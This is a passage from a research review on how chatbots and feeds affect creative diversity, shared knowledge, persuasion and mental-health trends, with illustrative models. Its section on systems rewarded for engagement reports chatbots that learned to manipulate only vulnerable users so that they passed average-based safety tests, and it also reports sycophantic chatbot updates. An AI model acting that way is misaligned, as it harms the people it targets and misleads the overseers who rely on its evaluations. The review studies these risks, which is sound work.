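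No member of a group could tell from their own results that the group's work was becoming more alike, and a trial comparing chatbot users with non-users would show an improvement. To detect the change, researchers have to compare different people's work.

### Better stories that resemble each other

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. A random third worked alone, and the rest could ask GPT-4 for either one short idea or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories. Writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those who worked alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable the story was). Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored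 highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can calculate how similar texts are. Access to one AI idea raised the average similarity score by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is about 11% of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, but the result for readers was a less varied set of stories.

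Later studies have mostly found similar effects. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, though it pooled only six results. Text written entirely by AI is even more uniform. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4 essays did. That comparison overstates chatbots' effect on human work, because people often change what a chatbot gives them.

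In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use a chatbot more freely. They asked 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a product pitch, with or without GPT-5 Mini, and rewarded half for quality and half for originality. Most AI users requested at least one complete draft, and the drafts were very similar. Many of the stories opened with "I woke up". People recovered much, but not all, of the lost variety by editing the drafts.

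Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied, mainly because people copied less of the AI's text. The smaller story experiment showed a similar difference, but that difference could have been due to chance. People with more AI experience relied more on the AI's suggestions and produced more uniform work, so the problem may not disappear as the public gets used to chatbots.

How much AI-assisted writing varies also depends on who makes the early decisions. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story with ChatGPT 3.5. The stories varied least when the AI planned and wrote everything and the students only approved its work. The model is old, but people who give a whole task to a modern AI agent and check the result at the end work in much the same way.

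### Similar wording or similar ideas

Losing variety in wording is less serious than losing variety in ideas, but most studies of writing can't separate the two. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) separated them in computer code by analysing 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where the competitors in each contest try to solve the same data problem. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in wording, but he found no such trend in how they approached the problem.

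One example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's results repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42 because of a joke in a comic novel. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a seed used 42, and the share had risen much faster since ChatGPT appeared. Burtch suggests that people converge on whatever they leave to the AI. Kaggle competitors still choose their method but let the AI fill in the details. If they left the method to the AI as well, their methods could converge too. Unlike most school essays or office reports, Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed.

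Other large datasets give a mixed picture. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform but did not change the core content. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes an art platform where the average AI-assisted work was less novel, but artists produced so much more that the total amount of novel work rose.

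*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of 52,000 chess players who improved with AI feedback but converged on similar openings. This may not be a loss if those openings are better.

Switching to a different chatbot may not give people more varied answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) cites research in which different models, asked to name prominent people in various fields, gave the same few names across languages. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) had two small models list twenty languages 100 times each. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian.

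### Opinions, effort and unnoticed mistakes

AI writing suggestions can change people's opinions as well as their text. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with a language model significantly affected people's opinions. Jakesch's team had set the assistant to favour one side, so the experiment doesn't show how far ordinary assistants shift opinion. If millions of people used an assistant with the same bias, their opinions could all move in one direction without anyone trying to persuade them.

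People may also think less when a chatbot does part of the work. In a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, participants wrote essays while researchers recorded their brain activity. Those who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most could not quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later wrote without AI, they did worse than people who had never used it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) calls this weak evidence because the study was small and short, and because neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means impaired thinking.

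Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite several other studies in which learners with AI help made less effort and gave thinner justifications. These studies, together with the experiments on delegating mental tasks that Diel and colleagues reviewed, make a short-term effect plausible. They were too short to show whether a population loses the ability to reason over several years.

A decline in checking would matter most when the chatbot is wrong. In the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, people could hardly tell which claims were false. Even experts make mistakes with AI, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists often misinterpret its recommendations. But Jo and Raghavan cite an experiment in which changing people's incentives substantially reduced their overreliance on AI in decisions. Some overreliance therefore seems to reflect how much effort people think a task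 deserves rather than a lost ability to judge.

More accurate chatbots would not necessarily solve this problem. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that more reliable answers give people less reason to understand them. A population could then hold mostly true beliefs while fewer and fewer people could explain or defend them. This is a philosophical argument without data, but a test of factual knowledge would miss the loss it describes.

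### Fewer questions asked in public

People can find answers on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, years after they were posted, but a chatbot's answer normally stays in a private conversation. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This comparison makes a general decline in such forums an unlikely explanation.

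Similarly, people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute, according to a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

These are the most direct measurements of a change in shared knowledge sources, but they measure activity, not what people know. Many of the questions people stopped posting on Stack Overflow may already have been answered there. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Knowledge in a company wiki still exists, though outsiders can't use or correct it.

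AI might also free people to contribute more valuable knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite field research in which customer-support staff resolved problems faster with AI, with the largest gains among the least experienced. If workers spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn, shared knowledge could grow. The research measured only productivity, so it doesn't show whether workers publish more.

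### How false beliefs could become locked in

The studies above measured people's work and behaviour. Predictions of a lasting decline come from mathematical models and simulations. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a population in which people learn from an AI that also learns from them:

1. Each person collects their own imperfect evidence about some fact.
2. The AI combines everyone's beliefs into an answer.
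3. Each person adds this answer to their own evidence, as though it came from an independent source.
4. The AI learns from the updated beliefs, which already contain its earlier answer, so it counts the same evidence again.

If there is one AI and N − 1 people, false beliefs become locked in when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each time a belief passes from the AI to the users and back, confidence is multiplied by the product of these two weights and the number of users. With 100 users and both weights at 0.08, the product is 0.64, so the returning confidence shrinks and new evidence leads everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.12, it is 1.44, so confidence grows by 44% on each round trip and new evidence soon has almost no effect.

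Having a billion users doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, because trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues caution. For example, if training gives all 100 users together the weight of one trusted source, λ₁ is 0.01. Lock-in then requires λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than their own evidence. The paper doesn't estimate either weight for real chatbots and users, so it doesn't establish whether the condition holds for them.

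The theorem also implies only that the final belief will differ from the truth, not that it will be far off. In the model, people's errors are independent, so most cancel out when the AI combines many beliefs. If individual estimates are typically off by 10 units, the average of 10,000 of them is off by about 0.1. Lock-in would do more damage where most people start with the same misconception and better evidence arrives later, because they would be too confident to accept it.

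Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model. In each round, the simulated people consulted an AI "authority" that had read all their opinions. On all four topics tested, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. But the same language model simulated both the people and the authority, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. Real people also talk to each other and see the results of their decisions.

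The researchers looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

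The result fits the loop, but it could also arise if people use a new version for different tasks. Even a real fall in variety wouldn't show that anyone had adopted a false belief or that the change was permanent.

The loop can also occur without retraining, when chatbots search the web and find text they wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this. It notes that a journalist who bases an article on ChatGPT's list of the best films ever made adds to the same loop, and that AI-text detectors would not flag the article.

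In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in another mathematical model that an AI can reliably improve a population's learning only if it updates slowly enough. In their model, replacing several specialised AIs with a single global one also makes learning worse on at least one subject.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Peterson simulates how unusual ideas could be lost. He represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 simulated people choose whether to learn from the full curve, learn from a cheaper AI that covers only the middle, or learn nothing. Whatever they learn becomes public knowledge, and every ten rounds a new generation assumes that the existing public knowledge is all there is.

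When the AI was 20% cheaper than learning from the full range of ideas, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when the two cost the same. There is no single tipping point. Knowledge narrows most when the AI is much cheaper and leaves out a lot, and when people are slow to notice that rare ideas have become valuable. Without new generations, knowledge of rare ideas still shrinks, but the loss does not keep growing.

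Peterson did not estimate these conditions from real behaviour, and his standard assumption about AI is severe, since the simulated AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, or over 40% of the curve. The effect was minimal when it left out only material beyond 2 standard deviations. Today's models contain a lot of information about obscure subjects, so the more relevant question may be how often they include it unprompted.

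The model by Acemoglu and colleagues is about effort. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A decline happens in five steps:

1. A person who works on a problem learns about their own case and also adds a little to general knowledge.
2. An AI gives them good advice about their case, so they make less effort.
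3. Less new general knowledge reaches the public.
4. The world keeps changing, so old knowledge becomes outdated and the stock shrinks.
5. Learning about one's own case pays off less without general knowledge, so people make even less effort.

The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, or how closely it lets people estimate the current state of the world:

next stock = 1 / (change in the world + 1 / (current stock + new contributions))

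For example, if the change in the world is 0.1 and the stock and the new contributions are both 5, the next stock is 1 / (0.1 + 1/10) = 5, so knowledge holds steady. If contributions halve to 2.5 and stay there, the stock shrinks until it levels off at about 3.9. Knowledge collapses only if people keep reducing their effort as the stock shrinks.

Whether more accurate AI makes knowledge collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't cause a self-reinforcing collapse. Above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it. If the AI's accuracy also exceeds a certain threshold, general knowledge collapses no matter how much the society started with.

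An elasticity of 4 is high, meaning that people would cut their effort by about 34% if learning became 10% less rewarding. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi call it the "pivotal unknown" and propose a way to measure it, but have not done so. Researchers can't calculate it from the fall in activity on Stack Overflow, because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for posting there or how much effort people moved elsewhere. The elasticity probably also varies between fields, because doctors have to complete years of training however good the AI is, while an amateur programmer can stop learning at any time.

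The most pessimistic results also rest on two strong assumptions. One is that advice about a particular case is useless without general knowledge, but someone can benefit from taking the right medicine without understanding it. The other is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention its role in designing new proteins. When they assumed instead that AI produces some general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge could still fall a long way but no longer reached zero.

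### What could prevent a decline

The committee example assumed that people make mistakes independently, but people often share the same myths. If most members believe the same myth, a chatbot that corrects it makes both the individual members and the majority more accurate. The experiments on conspiracy theories show that such corrections can last.

There is less evidence that chatbots expose people to a wider range of views. A chatbot can list several positions when asked. But a 2024 experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, cited by Peterson, suggests that searching with a language model may reinforce people's existing opinions because the model responds to hints of those opinions in their questions.

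People can also break the loop by checking what they learn. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people copy an AI that tracks the average belief of the population. Copying takes little effort, but it doesn't leave the population better off in the long run, because fewer people collect new information. The problem disappears if people investigate for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. They have to notice the failure, though, which is easier with a program that crashes than with a false claim about history.

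Acemoglu and colleagues derive a far more drastic remedy from their model. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes it as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The right cap depends on quantities that nobody has measured, and if it were too strict, people would get worse medical or financial advice for no benefit. The same model supports the safer policy of improving how people pool what they learn, such as through public forums and open repositories. In the model, this increases welfare at any elasticity and makes a collapse less likely.

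## Whether the harms have a ceiling

Some researchers expect the harm from feeds and chatbots to level off, while others think it could keep growing. They are often arguing about different things, because "no ceiling" can mean any of three claims that each need separate evidence: that harm will reach more and more people, that it will get worse for each person, or that it will never wear off.

Nearly 5 billion people already use social media, so it has less room to grow than chatbots, which are at an earlier stage. ChatGPT went from 200 million weekly users to 700 million in about a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts wrote for governments. If the risk to each user stayed the same, the number of people harmed would have risen 3.5-fold over that period.

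Harm can also deepen in people who already suffer from it, as when someone with a delusion stops seeing their family. It can last after the product is gone, especially if people have lost an ability. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions a study in which clinicians detected tumours during colonoscopies at a 6% lower rate after several months of AI assistance. How long such a loss lasts depends on whether the skill returns with practice.

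### An illustrative model

A simple model helps to separate the three claims. It is only an illustration, and its rates are invented. Let x be the share of a population with some problem, such as dependence on a chatbot. Each year, a fraction a of the people without the problem develop it, and a fraction r of those who have it recover:

change in x per year = a × (1 − x) − r × x

The share stops changing when recoveries balance new cases, which happens at

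x = a / (a + r)

If 2% of unaffected people develop the problem each year (a = 0.02) and 18% of affected people recover (r = 0.18), the share of people affected settles at 0.02 / 0.20 = 10%. Starting from zero, it reaches about 6% after five years and 9% after ten. Someone who saw only the first five years of data would see an unbroken rise and might conclude that it had no limit.

A single survey that finds the problem in 10% of people can't show how long it lasts. If people developed the problem and recovered from it at one-tenth the rate, the share affected would still settle at 10%, but the average case would last about 56 years instead of less than 6. Researchers can distinguish a passing difficulty from a lifelong one only by following the same people over time.

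Some harms also spread between people, for example when hostility provokes more hostility. If a harm spreads only in this way, at rate b, the equation becomes

change in x per year = b × x × (1 − x) − r × x

When b is below r, people recover faster than they affect others, and the harm dies out. When b is above r, the share of people affected settles at 1 − r/b. With r at 0.18, the share eventually falls to zero if b is 0.17, but settles at 10% if b is 0.20 and at 25% if b is 0.24. When b is close to r, a small change in a product or in people's habits can greatly change the share affected.

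Many harms probably arise both directly and by spreading between people. With a (direct onset) at 0.02, r (recovery) at 0.18 and b (spread between people) at 0.10, the share of people affected settles at about 17%, even though b is too low to sustain the harm by itself. An experiment on individuals would measure something like a but miss b, so researchers would expect 10%.

The share of people affected can't exceed 100%, so their number has a ceiling, though it may be very high. Severity has no limit in the model. If 10% of people are affected and the harm to each of them grows by 10% a year, the total harm doubles in just over seven years while the share stays the same. Surveys could miss this growth because a symptom questionnaire has a maximum score and the feeling thermometer stops at 0, so neither can record further worsening in people already at the end of the scale.

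The model applies the same rates to everyone and holds them constant over time. Most of the disagreement is about whether those rates will change, and in which direction.

### Resistance to persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in a 2020 book that people are much harder to fool than most of us think, because they compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and has a reason to mislead them. In his view, this is why propaganda and election campaigns usually change few minds. In 2023, he, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay applied the argument to generative AI. They argued that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but that falsehoods were already plentiful and reader demand limits their influence.

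The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives similar reasons why manipulation may be harder in everyday life than in a laboratory. Distributing content often costs more than producing it. Mistaken beliefs can have worse consequences for the people who hold them in real life than in an experiment, and people also hear competing views. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people had shared the material widely. The 2026 field experiment with a secretly persuasive chatbot fits this account, since users rarely gave it a chance to persuade them.

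Mercier's argument is less reassuring about a chatbot that agrees with its user. If people readily accept claims that fit their existing beliefs, they will also accept flattery and confirmation. Resistance to persuasion could therefore limit how many people a chatbot talks into a new belief, but not how far it leads someone already inclined to believe it. The argument about costs is also weaker for a company whose chatbot people consult every day, because the company has already paid to reach them.

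Experience with AI may not protect people from deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people who knew a lot about AI, or used it often, were as easy to deceive as anyone else. Labelling content as AI-generated did not reduce its power to manipulate.

### Concentrated exposure and wide reach

Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on online misinformation and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a small group strongly motivated to seek it out. They also argued that critics exaggerate the role of algorithms in this exposure. If the review is right, such content can have only a limited effect on the average person.

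The same finding is less reassuring about severity. A small group can still contain millions of people, and the harm to them may grow with each year of exposure. Budak and colleagues want platforms to be held accountable for these extremes, where they think harm is most likely. They also note that researchers know much less about countries outside North America and Western Europe.

A low average exposure to falsehoods also says little about content that misleads without being false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) compared the two in a study of vaccine posts on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, when Americans were deciding whether to be vaccinated against Covid-19. They worked in three steps:

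1. They showed 130 vaccine-related headlines to more than 18,000 people in survey experiments and measured how each one changed people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. They used these results, together with ratings from members of the public, to predict the effect of 13,206 popular links about vaccines.
3. They combined the predicted effect of each link with the number of times American Facebook users had seen it.

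Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than other posts that raised doubts about vaccines. But the flagged posts received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. Many more people saw unflagged posts, often from mainstream newspapers. One *Chicago Tribune* story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. Nearly 55 million people saw it on Facebook, more than six times the combined views of all the flagged posts.

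Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per American Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged misinformation. The unflagged content had less effect on each person who saw it, but its total effect was about 46 times as large because it reached many more people.

These totals are less certain than the view counts. Survey participants pay attention to headlines they might scroll past on Facebook, and a change in someone's intention to get vaccinated may not change whether they do. The study also didn't test how many people would have seen the *Tribune* story in a chronological feed, so it can't show how much of the effect came from Facebook's algorithm.

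The result does expose a weakness in a figure that sceptics find reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. This figure covers only flagged content, which had a small fraction of the total influence in the vaccine study. It would leave out accurate but one-sided answers that a chatbot gives to millions of people.

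### Systems rewarded for changing their users

The most direct argument that effects could get worse over time is that AI systems may learn to change their users when developers reward them for long-term engagement. An ordinary recommender system picks the post a user is most likely to respond to now. A system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions, can instead aim for the most engagement over weeks or months. It may get more engagement by changing the user than by serving the tastes they already have.

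Suppose a user responds to 10% of varied posts. They respond to only 5% of angry political posts at first, but to 20% once they have seen 20 of them and come to like them. Over 100 posts, the varied feed gets 10 responses and the angry feed gets 17 (1 from the first 20 posts and 16 from the other 80). A system that considers only the next post would never choose the angry feed, but one that learns from all 100 would, without any engineer deciding to make the user angry.

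In simulations by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), recommender systems trained for long-term engagement shifted users' preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. The researchers largely prevented this, while keeping much of the engagement, by penalising the system for moving preferences too far from where a harmless feed would have taken them.

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran similar tests with chatbots they had trained on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Such a chatbot could pass a safety test that measured average behaviour. Exposure to harmful content on social networks is concentrated among people who mostly seek it out, but a chatbot might learn to target the people it can influence.

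Chan, Carroll and colleagues (2023) think harms from AI systems will get harder to control as the systems plan further ahead and act with less human direction. They expect some of these harms to be delayed and spread across society, which would make them difficult to trace to a particular system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI agents and browsers could give models more information about a user and more ways to influence what the user does.

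The simulations show what a system can learn to do when rewarded, but not how far real people would change. A simulated user comes to prefer angry posts because a researcher wrote a rule that makes this happen. In the experiments on Facebook, large changes to the feed barely changed real users' attitudes within weeks. However, those experiments removed or reordered content and did not test a system trained to change people over a longer period.

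It is also unclear how many platforms use such training. Google researchers described in 2019 how they had used reinforcement learning to choose videos on YouTube, but the formula that X has published predicts immediate reactions. A company can get a similar result without reinforcement learning if its engineers test many versions of a feed and keep the ones that bring people back most often, since this favours any version that makes users more dependent. Changes in users' behaviour can also outlast the system that caused them, as when X users keep following the accounts it introduced them to.

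### Adaptation and repairs

People and companies respond to harm, which could lower the rate of new cases or speed up recovery. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, and its newer models produce much less delusional content than GPT-4o. Meta has agreed to default time limits for teenagers in its settlement with the states.

These repairs all followed harm that people could see. The flattery in the April 2025 update was so obvious that users complained at once. If a new version of a chatbot made each user lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, no individual would notice or report it. Companies would need a large trial to find such an effect. They may not run one because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company bears few of the consequences of the harm it causes when that harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, while a competitor that releases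 its product sooner may win customers.

Standard tests can miss a problem even when a company looks for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on language models that developers had further trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

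Users also adapt, but not always in ways that protect them. In the month-long British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, people's enjoyment of the warm versions wore off, while their sadness at parting from them grew.

Adaptation is a stronger argument against the harms growing endlessly than against their levelling off at a high level. Visible harm tends to provoke lawsuits, bad publicity and new rules, so a harm that kept getting worse would probably meet more resistance, while people might do very little about a steady harm they had come to regard as normal.

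### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

This argument assumes that society remains able to respond. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers what would happen if it did not. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI could cause a polycrisis in which several kinds of harm make each other worse until the combined damage destroys humanity's long-term potential.

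His main mechanism is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which makes the state less effective.
- The work of dealing with AI's harms uses up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in the UK.
- Rich people can protect themselves from the damage, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
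- Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

In the illustrative model, the recovery rate falls as harm spreads. If overloaded services cut it from 0.18 to 0.09, the share of people affected settles at 18% instead of 10%, even though the technology is no more harmful than before.

Bales also describes a feedback loop in which disinformation damages the economy, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people become more susceptible to disinformation. He notes that such loops are most worrying when each round is nearly as strong as the last. A simple calculation shows why. If the first round does h units of damage and each later round does a fraction q of the damage of the one before, then

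total damage = h / (1 − q), as long as q is below 1

The loop doubles the original damage if q is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if q is 0.9. If q is 1 or above, the total has no limit. A feedback loop therefore doesn't necessarily make harm grow forever, and Bales does not estimate the strength of the loop he describes. The worst outcomes in the models of knowledge collapse also depend on thresholds that nobody has measured.

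Bales wants to establish only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, so he concentrates on how things could go wrong and openly sets aside most of AI's benefits. He acknowledges that harms can also weaken each other, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He also thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little impact on elections so far. Much of his argument depends on cyberattacks, weapons and the concentration of wealth and power, so it would not show that psychological harm alone could become catastrophic.

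### What national trends can rule out

If the harm from social media kept growing, national statistics should eventually show it, and for years American data on teenagers seemed to. In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2011 to 16% in 2019 and 21% in 2021, then fell to 15% by 2024. The survey changed its methods during the pandemic, so the figures before and after are not strictly comparable, but that change does not explain the fall since 2021.

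Other American figures have also stopped rising. In the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national survey of high-school students, the share reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021 and was 40% in 2023. The suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, then fell in 2022.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that social media makes each generation of American teenagers steadily more depressed. They are consistent with a harm that has levelled off, or with one that is still growing slowly but is hidden by teenagers' recovery from the pandemic. Social media alone also does not easily explain the increase in suicide, which began in 2007, when few teenagers had a smartphone.

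Two trends can coincide without one causing the other. Teenage depression fell in the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as chatbots spread, but hardly anyone would credit ChatGPT with the improvement on that basis. The same caution applies to the decade when depression and Instagram use rose together.

Comparing countries helps somewhat, because algorithmic feeds have spread almost everywhere. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured affective polarisation in 12 wealthy democracies over about four decades. It rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries, and fell in the remaining six, including Germany, Sweden and Norway.

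The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that social media inevitably makes a country more polarised. But feeds may still worsen hostility where politicians and television already encourage it, as in the United States, and do little elsewhere. Where polarisation fell, it might have fallen further without social media. The data end around 2020, before chatbots were in wide use.

Trends alone can't show what caused them because too many things change at once. If better mental health care reduced the share of depressed teenagers by 2 percentage points over five years while chatbots increased it by 2 points, the national figure would not move, and harm to hundreds of thousands of people would be hidden. Finding it would require comparing groups with different exposure, such as the colleges that got Facebook at different times.

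A trend is more useful for testing a prediction made in advance. Three years of decline count against a theory that implies depression will rise every year as long as teenagers use social media heavily. Haidt's theory does not strictly imply a yearly rise, since a harm that had already reached every peer group could stay high without growing.

### Official and expert assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concludes that the risks of AI manipulation could either rise sharply, through training methods and growing dependence on AI, or plateau because of real-world complications. It finds strong evidence that AI can influence people in the laboratory, but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside it. The field experiment published later that year supports the expectation of a plateau for political persuasion, but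 it didn't test dependence.

The experts see this uncertainty as part of a wider dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The possibility of a ceiling affects this choice because a three-year delay matters less for a harm that has levelled off and that people recover from quickly than for one that is still growing or can't be undone.

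Other international bodies have mostly identified risks without estimating their size. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, published in July, includes a section headed "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality". SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes the conclusions of a workshop of more than 30 specialists, which the World Health Organization published in March 2026. The specialists recommended that governments recognise the use of generative AI, including general-purpose chatbots not designed for therapy, as a public mental health concern, and that researchers track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.

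The AI Psychological Research Coalition, a group of psychologists and campaigners, has since tried to organise that research. Its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced the results of the group's first conference, held at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. Lawyers and parents also attended, according to Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026).

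According to SmarterArticles, the participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- learning and other mental abilities
- relationships and attachment
- identity and the control of emotions
- overreliance and dependence
- knowledge and information
- the development of children and adolescents

They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review they will keep updating. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, called the situation a "public health emergency". The agenda doesn't establish this, because it lists what researchers still need to find out.

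The coalition combines research with advocacy. Fairplay (2026), a non-profit that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, announced in February that it was joining, along with the Center for Humane Technology and others. The group was then called the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. It has since dropped "Harms" from its name, which was sensible because it also needs to find out when chatbots help people or have no effect.

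The coalition has invited adults to submit anonymous accounts of significant changes in their behaviour, mood or relationships after long use of a chatbot. These accounts can alert researchers to severe or unfamiliar harms, but they cannot show how common those harms are.

A survey by the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, one of the coalition's founders, comes closer to measuring how many people are affected. SmarterArticles reports that he questioned more than 2,000 pupils at middle schools in one American state. More than half used chatbots, and roughly two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. One survey can't show whether that preference is spreading or whether children grow out of it. Asking the same children again each year would let researchers estimate both rates in the simple model, which are how quickly children acquire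 the preference and how quickly they lose it.
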